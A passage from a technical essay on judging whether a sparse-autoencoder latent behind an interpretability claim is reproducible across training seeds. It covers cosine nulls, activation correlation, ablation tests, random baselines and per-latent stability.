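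### Averages over a whole dictionary

Many studies compress the table of cosines into one score. The mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) averages every latent's nearest-neighbour cosine. The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) averages the absolute cosines under the best one-to-one pairing:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_j C_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{PW\text{-}MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i} |C_{i,\pi(i)}| .$$

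In the example with three latents, MMCS is 0.64 and PW-MCC is 0.62. Both are below 0.7, although two of the three latents have matches.

In a position paper at ACL 2026, Song and colleagues argue that interpretability research should prioritize dictionaries that come out the same in every run, and they propose PW-MCC as a standard measure of this. On synthetic data, where they knew the true features, they found that PW-MCC was a good proxy for how well an SAE had recovered them. On language-model activations, they reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs, and pairs of latents with higher similarity tended to have more similar explanations. This result is more hopeful than Paulo and Belrose's, but Song and colleagues present 0.80 as achievable with suitable design choices, so a reviewer can't assume that a developer's dictionary would reach it.

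Even for a dictionary that does, the average is little evidence about one named latent. An average of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a counterpart at 0.80, or that three quarters have one at 0.97 and the rest have only unrelated partners at 0.29. In the extreme case, nearly two thirds of the latents could be just below 0.7, if all the others were at 1. The developer's latent could be anywhere in this distribution, and the developer picked it for what it seems to represent, not at random.

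A low average is no more informative. *PhysSAE*, which trains SAEs on networks that solve differential equations, treats a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as low consistency. That is fair for the dictionary as a whole, but the mean would be the same if half of the latents had a counterpart at a cosine of 0.7 and the other half were at zero.

The average cosine and the share of latents matched can rank two comparisons differently. In the dictionary of 15 latents from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, one pair of seeds had 12 latents matched and an average cosine of 0.850. Another pair had 14 matched but a lower average, 0.834. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* sensibly reports the mean maximum cosine, the share of latents above 0.7 and the share passing the strict encoder-decoder rule together. These figures all summarize the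 whole dictionary, so a reviewer still needs the result for the specific latent in the claim.

### What chance alone would produce

A search through thousands of latents always finds a nearest one, so the reviewer has to know the null, which is the nearest latent's expected score if the two dictionaries had nothing in common.

The simplest null replaces the second dictionary with random directions. Cosines between random directions in d dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√d, and the largest of m such cosines is roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above zero, which gives

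$$C_{\text{null}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}} .$$

This approximation gives 0.19 for m = 8,192 latents and d = 512 dimensions, and 0.08 for m = 131,072 and d = 4,096. The wider dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match, but the result depends on m only through its logarithm, so the extra dimensions matter far more. The approximation is roughly 10% too high at these sizes. Liu derives a more exact version in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, with predictions within 0.03% of simulated baselines for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

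A cosine of 0.7 easily rules out a chance match of this kind. With 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the probability that any of them reaches 0.7 is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. The margin is narrower in small models. Liu trained SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, and their MMCS levelled off at 0.73. That is 2.44 times the null, so the null was about 0.30. If the null were 0.08, the same MMCS would be about nine times the null.

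Two latents can have a cosine well above chance without being the same latent. Leask and colleagues describe a "make sure" latent in their GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents. Its nearest neighbours in the dictionary of 768 latents have cosines of around 0.3 with it. That is more than twice the null, which is about 0.13 for GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, but they conclude that the latent has no counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

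### Related neighbours and crowded directions

The more likely mistake with a threshold of 0.7 is to accept a related latent as the same one. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so two of the reviewer's latents could each have a cosine of 0.7 with the developer's latent and still be nearly perpendicular to each other, with a cosine of −0.02. Both would count as matches, but they couldn't both be the same feature as the developer's.

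Paulo and Belrose give examples of latent pairs at different cosines, with explanations written by a language model. At 0.75, both explanations describe percent signs. At 0.44, one latent fires on abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, and the other on punctuation marks. The examples are helpful but not representative, because above 0.7 Paulo and Belrose selected pairs in which both latents had high-scoring explanations. The examples don't show how often the latents in a pair at 0.75 represent two related concepts, such as deception and fiction.

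A fixed cosine threshold doesn't account for how close the developer's latent is to others in its own dictionary. A reviewer who has that dictionary can compute these cosines. If the "fraud/deception" latent has a neighbour at cosine 0.75 that fires on roleplay, a candidate in the second dictionary at 0.75 from the "fraud/deception" latent might be the counterpart of either. If the nearest neighbour is at 0.3, the same candidate is a much more convincing match.

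Real activations also make the random-direction null too lenient. It assumes that decoder vectors are equally likely to point anywhere in the d dimensions, but a model's activations may vary much more along some directions than others, and SAEs learn latents where the activations are. If the vectors effectively occupy only k dimensions, the cosine expected by chance depends on k instead of d. The best of 8,192 random directions reaches a cosine of about 0.5 in 50 dimensions and about 0.7 in 20. Two dictionaries could therefore produce "matches" at 0.7 in a crowded enough region even if they had nothing in common except that region. According to Ghosh and colleagues' account of earlier work, the latents that change from seed to seed tend to cluster in such low-dimensional regions, so a reviewer would need a stricter null for them.

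One way to build a chance baseline is to draw random vectors with the same covariance as the model's activations, so that they concentrate in the same directions, and search them for the developer's latent as if they were a second dictionary. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high the best cosine gets when the vectors reflect only the overall shape of the activations. If the latent's match in the real second dictionary has no higher a cosine, the match is evidence that both dictionaries cover the same region, but not that they contain the same latent.

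### Calibrating the scores

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) reports every stability score next to its null, the value that random dictionaries would get on that score. Each score needs its own null because the way similarity is measured affects how similar random dictionaries appear. For example, taking absolute cosines counts negative cosines as similarity too, which raises the scores of random pairs.

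The main finding of *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* is that, in short training runs on a stored set of activations, reconstruction error could appear to have converged while the similarity of the decoder vectors was still within 1.5% of the null. An SAE could therefore look finished by the usual measure when its decoder agreed with another run's hardly better than a random one would. Longer training raised the agreement between decoders, although measures based on activations and function lagged behind. The paper recommends reporting reconstruction together with calibrated decoder matching, agreement of activations on held-out data, and tests against ground truth or downstream tasks.

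A reviewer who finds no match can run the same search for a few hundred other latents from the developer's dictionary, if the developer shares them. If the second dictionary's latents generally match these no better than random vectors would, the search was unlikely to succeed for any latent, and its failure is not evidence about the one in the claim.

A score far above the null can still be misleading if the training procedure made the dictionaries similar. Liu observed this with resampling, which restarts dead latents during training. Resampling raised the MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the score then fell below that of runs without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics, not to anything the SAEs had learned about the model.

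Shared starting weights can have a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, and they suspect this is why another group could match latents across layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of the archetypal SAE design to shared initialisation. A reviewer should therefore use a different seed from the developer's or, if the developer won't disclose the seed, compare the second dictionary's starting weights with the developer's finished decoder vectors. A match found after training is not independent evidence if the developer's latent already had a close match in those starting weights.

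## Matching two latents by when they fire and what they do

A latent's decoder vector gives the direction it adds to the reconstruction, but not the tokens on which it fires. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), which is about tracing features across layers, makes this point about cosine matching in general. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that matching latents by direction and matching them by firing can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly.

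Suppose each SAE has two latents with the same French direction, one that fires on contracts and one that fires on all other French text. The contract latent of the first SAE and the non-contract latent of the second have a cosine of 1 but never fire on the same token. Conversely, if the evaluation text consists only of French contracts, a French latent and a legal latent might fire on the same tokens even though their directions are perpendicular.

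A nearest neighbour by cosine can also be a poor match because some decoder vectors are the nearest match for many unrelated concepts. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, audited a production SAE and found a handful of vectors that matched dozens of concepts this way. So a reviewer who finds a candidate by cosine should also compare how the two latents behave.

### Correlation of activations

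The reviewer runs the model on held-out text, which neither SAE saw in training, records both latents' activations on every token t, and computes their Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (z_t^A - \bar z^A)(z_t^B - \bar z^B)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_t^A - \bar z^A)^2 \, \sum_t (z_t^B - \bar z^B)^2}} .$$

The bars denote averages over all tokens. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suvorikova and colleagues use a version that doesn't subtract the averages, which makes little difference for latents that rarely fire.

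Unlike the cosine, this measure does not require the developer to share the latent's vector. The developer could record the latent's activations on texts supplied by the reviewer and share only those. The reviewer could then search the second dictionary for the latent whose activations correlate best with them. For the "toxic persona" latent, this would be far better than using a handful of published passages to look for a counterpart. *Beyond SAEs* does something similar for an image model, pairing latents once by decoder cosine and once, independently, by how strongly they fire on each of 50,000 images.

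*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether latents matched by cosine similarity also fire together. It uses TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, trained with three seeds. For every latent that has a match with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both other runs, it correlates the latent's activations with those of its best match over 1.31 million held-out tokens. The median correlation is 0.90, compared with 0.03 or lower for the second-best match, the nearest neighbour in the latent's own dictionary, and a random latent that fires about equally often.

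This result removes much of the worry that a threshold of 0.7 mostly matches latents to related neighbours. The median correlation was higher in the most crowded tenth of latents (0.95), where such mistakes should be most likely, than in the most isolated tenth (0.87). But the test left out borderline cases, because it covered only latents that had already matched in every other run. The runs also shared their data order, which probably makes latents easier to match. Half of the pairs were below the median of 0.90, so the reviewer should compute the correlation for the pair in question instead of assuming it.

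The choice of text can change the result. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, and found that the same SAEs' activation patterns differed more on stories about family than on stories about animals. The gap was small (2.6%) and did not hold uniformly in larger models. For a claim about deception, ordinary web text may contain so few relevant passages that the correlation depends almost entirely on the other passages, so it makes sense to add the examples and near misses from the direct tests to the text.

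### Overlap of the tokens on which both fire

A simpler measure ignores the strength of the activations and counts tokens. The intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. Take an invented case with a million held-out tokens, in which the developer's latent and the reviewer's candidate have a decoder cosine of 0.95:

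| | Candidate fires | Candidate does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's latent fires | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Developer's latent does not fire | 400 | 997,600 | 998,000 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The IoU is 100 / (100 + 1,900 + 400), or 4%. The two latents' directions match extremely well, but the candidate misses 95% of the tokens on which the developer's latent fires. Chance doesn't explain the overlap, since two unrelated latents with these totals would share about one token. The two latents probably cover different parts of one broader concept.

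Different kinds of disagreement can produce the same IoU. If all 500 of the candidate's tokens were among the developer's 2,000, the IoU would be 25%, and the candidate would look like a narrower version of the developer's latent. But two latents that each fire on 1,000 tokens and share 400 also have an IoU of 25%, and neither is contained in the other. The reviewer should therefore report the shared tokens as a share of each latent's total. Suvorikova and colleagues found a lopsided pair using activation energy (squared activation) instead of token counts. Both latents fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method assigned 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second latent's energy.

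IoU gives a barely active token the same weight as a strongly active one, while correlation gives most of the weight to the strongest. In the invented case, if every activation has the same strength, the correlation is 0.10. If the activations on the 100 shared tokens are ten times as strong as the others, the correlation rises to 0.90, although the IoU is still 4%. So the median correlation of 0.90 on Pythia-70M shows that matched latents agree on their strongest activations, but they could agree much less on the weak ones. If the developer uses the feature as a monitor, the reviewer should calculate the overlap at the monitor's alarm threshold, because only firings above it matter.

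### Agreement of written explanations

Latents can also be compared by what they appear to mean. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) has a language model caption each latent separately, using the tokens that activate it, and then judge whether the two captions are similar. Because the ratings fluctuate, it repeats the evaluation five times. Captions can be compared across layers, and in principle across models, where decoder vectors have no common space. They can also show that two latents with moderate cosine similarity respond to the same concept.

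Captions are too coarse to show that two latents are the same. The three apostrophe latents that Cunningham and colleagues found could all have been captioned "apostrophes", even though they fire on different cases. A captioning model could also describe the same latent as "deception" in one run and "assumed identity" in another, which would look like a failed match. And because captions usually come from the strongest activations, they can miss differences among weaker ones, as correlation can. I would be more comfortable using captions to find candidate matches than to accept them.

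### Effects on the model's output

The most demanding comparison is of the two latents' effects on the model's output. The reviewer ablates the developer's latent and the candidate separately, each time subtracting the latent's contribution, z·d, from the activation vector at every token and running the remaining layers. The reviewer can then check whether the two ablations change the output in similar ways.

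If the later layers respond to small changes roughly linearly, the similarity of the two effects has a simple form, which Suvorikova and colleagues derive:

$$\text{similarity of effects} = \rho \cdot \cos(J d^A, J d^B).$$

Here ρ is the similarity of the activations (the correlation without subtracting averages), and J is the matrix by which the later layers transform a small change. Since a cosine is at most 1, the effects can't be more similar than the activations. In the invented case with equal strengths, ρ is 0.10, so the similarity of effects is at most 0.10 even though the decoder cosine is 0.95. Latents with perpendicular directions can also have the same effect, if J maps the difference between their directions to zero.

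In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) ran this test on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, paired their latents with the Hungarian algorithm, and ablated both members of each pair. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most 25% of the squared size of the first effect. The pass rates in the three settings were 12%, 41% and 70%. Every pair that passed had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7, but only 59%, 79% and 89% of the pairs with such cosines passed.

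Li also explains why direction is insufficient. If we compare what the two latents add at the layer itself, before the later layers process it, the squared difference relative to the first latent's contribution is

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + s^2 - 2\,s\,c\,\rho ,$$

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is again the similarity of the activations, and s is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. The error is near zero only if all three are near 1. For the invented pair with equal strengths, s is 0.5 and the error is 1.16, which is worse than the error of 1 from ablating nothing at all in the second SAE. If the shared activations are ten times as strong, it falls to 0.28, just above Li's limit.

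By this formula, a pair needs c·ρ of at least 0.87 to get the error down to 0.25, so a pair with a cosine of 0.7 can't get there even if the two latents fire identically. Li's rule for predicting a pass from the vectors alone requires a decoder cosine of 0.96 and an encoder cosine of 0.71, and it was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore much too low if "the same feature" means that one latent can stand in for the other. But Li's 25% limit is a choice, and the results come from image models with SAEs trained on only 4,000 images.

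The layer error predicted the outcome better than the cosines did, and it doesn't require running the later layers. But one pair had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45, and the gap remained on new images. The full ablation is feasible for one named latent, so there is little reason to rely on the layer error instead.

Comparing the effects of amplifying two latents can overstate how well they match, because steering usually acts at every token, whether or not the latent fires there. Two latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95 will steer the model in almost the same way even if they never fire together. Multiplying each latent's activation by a constant avoids this problem because it intervenes only where the latent fires.

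In a substitution test, the reviewer removes one latent's contribution and inserts the other's. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* scores such replacements by the model's prediction loss and by how well the SAE still reconstructs the activations. *Med-SegLens* (2026) swaps latents between two SAEs for medical images, one trained on images of adults and one on images of children. Swapping the latents that the two SAEs shared preserved the structure of the activations, while swapping the others produced diffuse or inactive responses. This test replaces the activations but keeps the first SAE's decoder vectors, so it mainly checks when the latents fire. It also swaps all the shared latents at once, so one bad match could go unnoticed among many good ones.

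Substitution can also show whether several latents together can replace one. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to each latent in the first. In each setting, between 544 and 2,048 pairs failed the condition on the two cosines, and the weighted sum was an adequate substitute in at most 11 of them. In these SAEs, at least, most missing latents were not simply spread over several others.

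*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) ablates single latents in Gemma 2 2B and records the change in the next-token distribution. Its central argument is that the result depends on the token position where the change is measured. Its SAEs all shared one seed, so it treats the instability it found as a lower bound on the instability across seeds. The reviewer should choose the texts and token positions before running either ablation.

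### SAEs with random parts

All these tests compare two latents, but developers more often offer behavioural evidence about one, typically that it has a clear label and that steering with it changes the model's behaviour. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined how strong such evidence is by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values.

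Each of the three baselines keeps part of the SAE at or near its random start. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, so only the encoder learns. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. A frozen encoder keeps its random vectors, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. If the standard scores measure whether an SAE has found the model's features, a fully trained SAE should beat all three easily.

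The trained SAE scored slightly higher than the best baseline on two tests and slightly lower on a third. On interpretability, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the baseline 0.87. For this score, one language model describes a latent from its top texts, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. On sparse probing, which classifies texts by a concept using the single most predictive latent, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the baseline 0.69. Causal editing tries to change one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. On this test, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the baseline 0.73.

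These figures do not all come from the same baseline. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs the correct width and sparsity. In the realistic setting, where some features are much more common than others, all four architectures explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This matters for safety claims because a feature for deception may well be rare. TopK's advantage did not carry over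 to real activations, where its frozen versions were again competitive.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the transformer instead. According to Korznikov and colleagues' summary of their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, SAEs find features even in transformers with random weights, which have no learned structure. A plausible reason is that the input is still real text. Even a random network passes on information about which words it received, and an SAE can turn that into readable latents.

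A readable latent with a causal effect is weak evidence of a unit that the model uses. The label may reflect structure in the text, and steering can work because the latent's direction partly overlaps with whatever the model does use. The evidence is weaker still when the latent was picked from a large dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a given concept by chance, and OpenAI chose the "toxic persona" latent from 2.1 million.

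### Replies to the random baselines

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests. A vector kept at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can align with a real feature far more closely than a random direction would. Korznikov and colleagues describe the adjustments as vanishingly small, which seems wrong to me given these numbers. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which lowers the attainable cosine to 0.31, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68, but it fell to 0.55 with a fully frozen decoder.

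That 0.55 is close to the score of about 0.5 that an intervention should get for doing nothing, because the metric averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone. In one run on Llama 3 8B, a frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, and the fully trained one only 0.527. A near-tie at that level mostly shows that neither SAE could edit the model well.

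Trained SAEs also had a statistically significant lead in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, across layers, models and baselines. The benchmarks may also be too noisy to show a real difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite, and concluded that two of its metrics should not be used and that the others are noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than the field had assumed.

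These replies are a better defense of SAEs than of the developer's evidence. If a benchmark can't distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one, for whatever reason, a good score on it does not show that the dictionary found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. They also consider the objection that latents may be meaningful only in groups. With five latents per concept instead of one, the best frozen baselines were still within about 8% of the trained SAEs. That objection would also count against a claim about one named latent.

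Comparing dictionaries across seeds avoids part of the problem. A latent from a frozen decoder could be readable and useful for probing, but it would not reappear under another seed, because the two decoders contain unrelated random directions. With 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the best cosine expected by chance is only about 0.1. In Li's experiments, none of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed the ablation test when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder. This control is fairly easy, since random directions would rarely come close enough to pass. Li's more interesting control keeps the decoder vectors and shuffles the encoders among the latents, so that every pair has a cosine of 1, and none of those 640 pairs passed either.

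Shared starting weights would remove this protection, especially in short runs. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 10% of training, a JumpReLU SAE's decoder vectors were still close to their random starting directions, even though the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

Using different seeds does not address the result of Heap and colleagues, because both SAEs could pick up the same structure from the text. To check for this, the reviewer can train an SAE on a copy of the model with randomised weights and search it for a match by activation correlation, since directions are not comparable between the two models. If a latent there fires on the same tokens as the developer's "deception" latent, the developer's latent probably tracks particular words. As a second control, the reviewer can train an SAE with a frozen random decoder on the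 real model and see whether it also has a readable "deception" latent that changes behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for each of their SAEs, so both controls take little compute on a model of that size.

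## What changes when only the random seed changes

After choosing a matching rule, a reviewer still needs to know how often latents match when the claim is sound. The simplest experiment is to retrain the SAE with a new seed, keeping the model, the training text and all other settings fixed.

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with different random seeds on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token on its own. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under the strict rule, which requires both encoder and decoder vectors to agree, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, which has 50 times as many parameters, two dictionaries of 131,072 latents shared about 30%.

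The 2025 preprint gives the same two figures. Paulo and Belrose added there that close to 60% of learned features might depend on the seed, but left this out of the ICLR 2026 version. That was sensible because a latent can lack a close counterpart even if the second dictionary covers the same concept in another way. The later version also calls orphan latents "unpaired".

An earlier blog post about the same work from EleutherAI, both authors' research group, put the shared portion at 53% for what looks like the same setup. It's not clear why the figure later fell to 42%, so it would be unwise to treat that as a precise constant. The post also shows that the cosine threshold isn't the only reason for the low overlap. At 131,072 latents, the encoder and decoder pairings gave different partners for more than 30% of latents, regardless of the cosines.

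### What raises and lowers the overlap

Paulo and Belrose varied one setting at a time on Pythia-160M. Dictionaries trained from different seeds overlapped less when they were wider or had more latents active per token, and more when they were trained longer. The overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar decline with width. In its Gemini SAEs, 91.8% of latents matched between two seeds at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The widest SAEs also had twice as many latents active per token as the others, so width may not explain the whole drop.

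Overlap between seeds also depends on the SAE's design. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with the L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found that seeds shared more than 90% of latents on GPT-2, but those studies used narrower dictionaries and the L1 design. However, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones in the settings they selected for *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the conflict.

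### Nine seeds

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in one SAE were still orphans, with no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would have no match however many seeds they added.

If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, independently of the other runs, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would have no match in eight runs. The actual share was 35%, about 27 times as high, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. If that 35% have practically no chance of a match, the rest must match about 65% of the time to produce an average of 42%.

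An orphan latent can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose also scored written explanations of the latents by how well they predicted which passages activate them. Latents that reappeared in more runs had better explanations on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its behaviour with 86.5% accuracy. Its partner in the other SAE, with which it had a cosine of 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text. Another fires on "the" and similar words in disclaimers, licences and court documents. Its explanation was 91% accurate, and its cosine with its partner was 0.27.

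Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs because the first explanation was good and the second bad, so the pairs aren't typical. They still show that a developer can honestly report a latent with a clear label and convincing top texts, even though most other training runs would not produce it.

### A reappearance probability for each latent

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures how likely each latent is to reappear. It trains N + 1 SAEs that differ only in their seeds, takes one as the anchor, and counts how many of the other N contain a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. For latent i, the estimated reappearance probability is

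$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j\, d_i^{(0)} \cdot d_j^{(k)} \ge 0.7\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 if run k has a match and 0 if it doesn't. In the main experiment, N is 95. Each of the 96 TopK SAEs has 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens of residual stream activations from layer 7 of GPT-2.

The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, but relatively few latents were near that value. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group reappeared in almost none. The paper calls 52.2% of latents stable, meaning their probability was at least 0.95, and 9.8% unstable, meaning it was at most 0.05.

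That leaves 38% in neither group. Many are probably near one end of the range, for example at 0.93, but given the overall mean of 0.75, the 38% as a whole must average roughly 0.6 to 0.67. For latents like these, whether a reviewer finds a match in a single new dictionary depends largely on chance.

The mean of 0.75 and the 42% aren't comparable, because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match and used different models and widths. Even on the same model at the same width, the results differ widely. For Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* classes 9.6% of latents at layer 7 as unstable, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that 35% had no match in eight other runs. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter matching rule and trained their SAEs on the output of an MLP instead of the residual stream. A developer who quotes a reassuring share of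 stable latents should therefore also state the matching rule and which activations the SAE was trained on.

### What stable and unstable latents are like

On GPT-2, unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they less often reach very high activations. The two groups overlap heavily, though. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the most frequent latents tended to reappear in every run and the rarest in none, but many orphans fired more often than latents that reappeared in every run.

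The groups also respond to different things. Unstable latents mostly have explanations about spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable ones more often have explanations about phrases, grammar or topics, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, reflexive pronouns, or words for peace and calm. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appears in 38.9% of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. Given 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable from their explanations alone in 88 of 100 cases.

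*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares how much the two groups matter by removing random sets of latents from the SAE's reconstruction. It removes four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than compensates for the difference in firing frequency. Explained variance still falls only slightly when the unstable latents are removed, but substantially when the stable ones are. The paper also inserts the damaged reconstructions into GPT-2, where removing stable latents harms next-token prediction much more.

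These results are mildly encouraging for safety claims. A latent for deception or a toxic persona, if its label is right, represents a topic or a kind of character instead of a spelling pattern, and developers usually choose latents that have a visible effect on the model. Both properties are more common among stable latents. But safety-relevant concepts may be rare in training text, which would make their latents less likely to be stable. The average effect on next-token loss is a poor measure of a rare latent's importance, because a latent that matters only when the model is about to deceive someone would barely change the average over ordinary web text. None of these studies reports separate figures for safety-related latents.

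The most useful control repeats the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. It tests a worry raised by Heap and colleagues' results, that two SAEs might agree only because both pick up structure in the text. On the random GPT-2, explanations could still score highly, but the stable share collapsed over a wide range of cosine thresholds. In this model, at least, structure in the text alone rarely produced directions that reappeared. Reappearance therefore provides evidence beyond what a readable label provides. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends it as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check".

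It is a filter for directions, however, and says less about what latents do, as the ablations by Li showed for image models.

### How far the shares depend on the setup

The stable and unstable shares on GPT-2 change considerably with the design of the SAE. These figures are for layer 7 and a width of 16,384:

| SAE design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
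| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

This supports Paulo and Belrose on both the L1 penalty and the number of active latents. The L1 design is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations less accurately. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trains the TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on more tokens, from 10 million up to 10 billion, the unstable share falls at first and then levels off at about 8%.

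The share of unstable latents also depends on the layer. At the same width, it was 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model, it was 4.2% at layer 7 and 0.5% at layer 18. This complicates the impression from Paulo and Belrose that larger models give less reproducible dictionaries. Their dictionary for Llama was also four times as wide as the one for Pythia-160M, so the low figure of 30% may be due more to width than to model size.

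*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that stability falls much more steeply as k, the number of active latents, rises. After a billion tokens, 64.2% of its Pythia-70M latents were stable (matched in both other runs) at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

Dead latents account for some of the collapse at k = 256, where 69.3% of latents never fired, compared with 1.4% or fewer at the smaller values of k. But only about 16% of the latents that did fire were stable, so the collapse must have another cause as well. Choosing a separate cosine threshold for each k didn't close the gap.

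The figure for live latents is the relevant one for a reviewer. A developer's latent is live by definition, because the developer has texts on which it fires. Counting millions of dead latents could make the claim look much less likely to replicate than it is.

### Why the overall share is the wrong number for one claim

Like an average cosine, an overall share hides how much individual latents differ. Suppose the latents in each of two dictionaries have an average probability of 0.75 of reappearing. In the first dictionary, every latent has that probability, while in the second, three quarters of the latents always reappear and the rest never do.

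In the first dictionary, a latent that fails to match in one run will probably match in another, and the chance of two failures in a row is only about 6%. In the second, one run is enough, because a latent that fails to match once will fail every time. A reviewer who knows only that the average match rate is 0.75 can't tell whether training a third dictionary is worthwhile.

The GPT-2 dictionaries are between these extremes. The published mean and the shares of stable and unstable latents imply that a latent that matched in one run would match in the next at least about 85% of the time, while one that failed to match would do so less than half the time. A reviewer can therefore infer a good deal about the second run from the first, but a single failure to match is far from conclusive.

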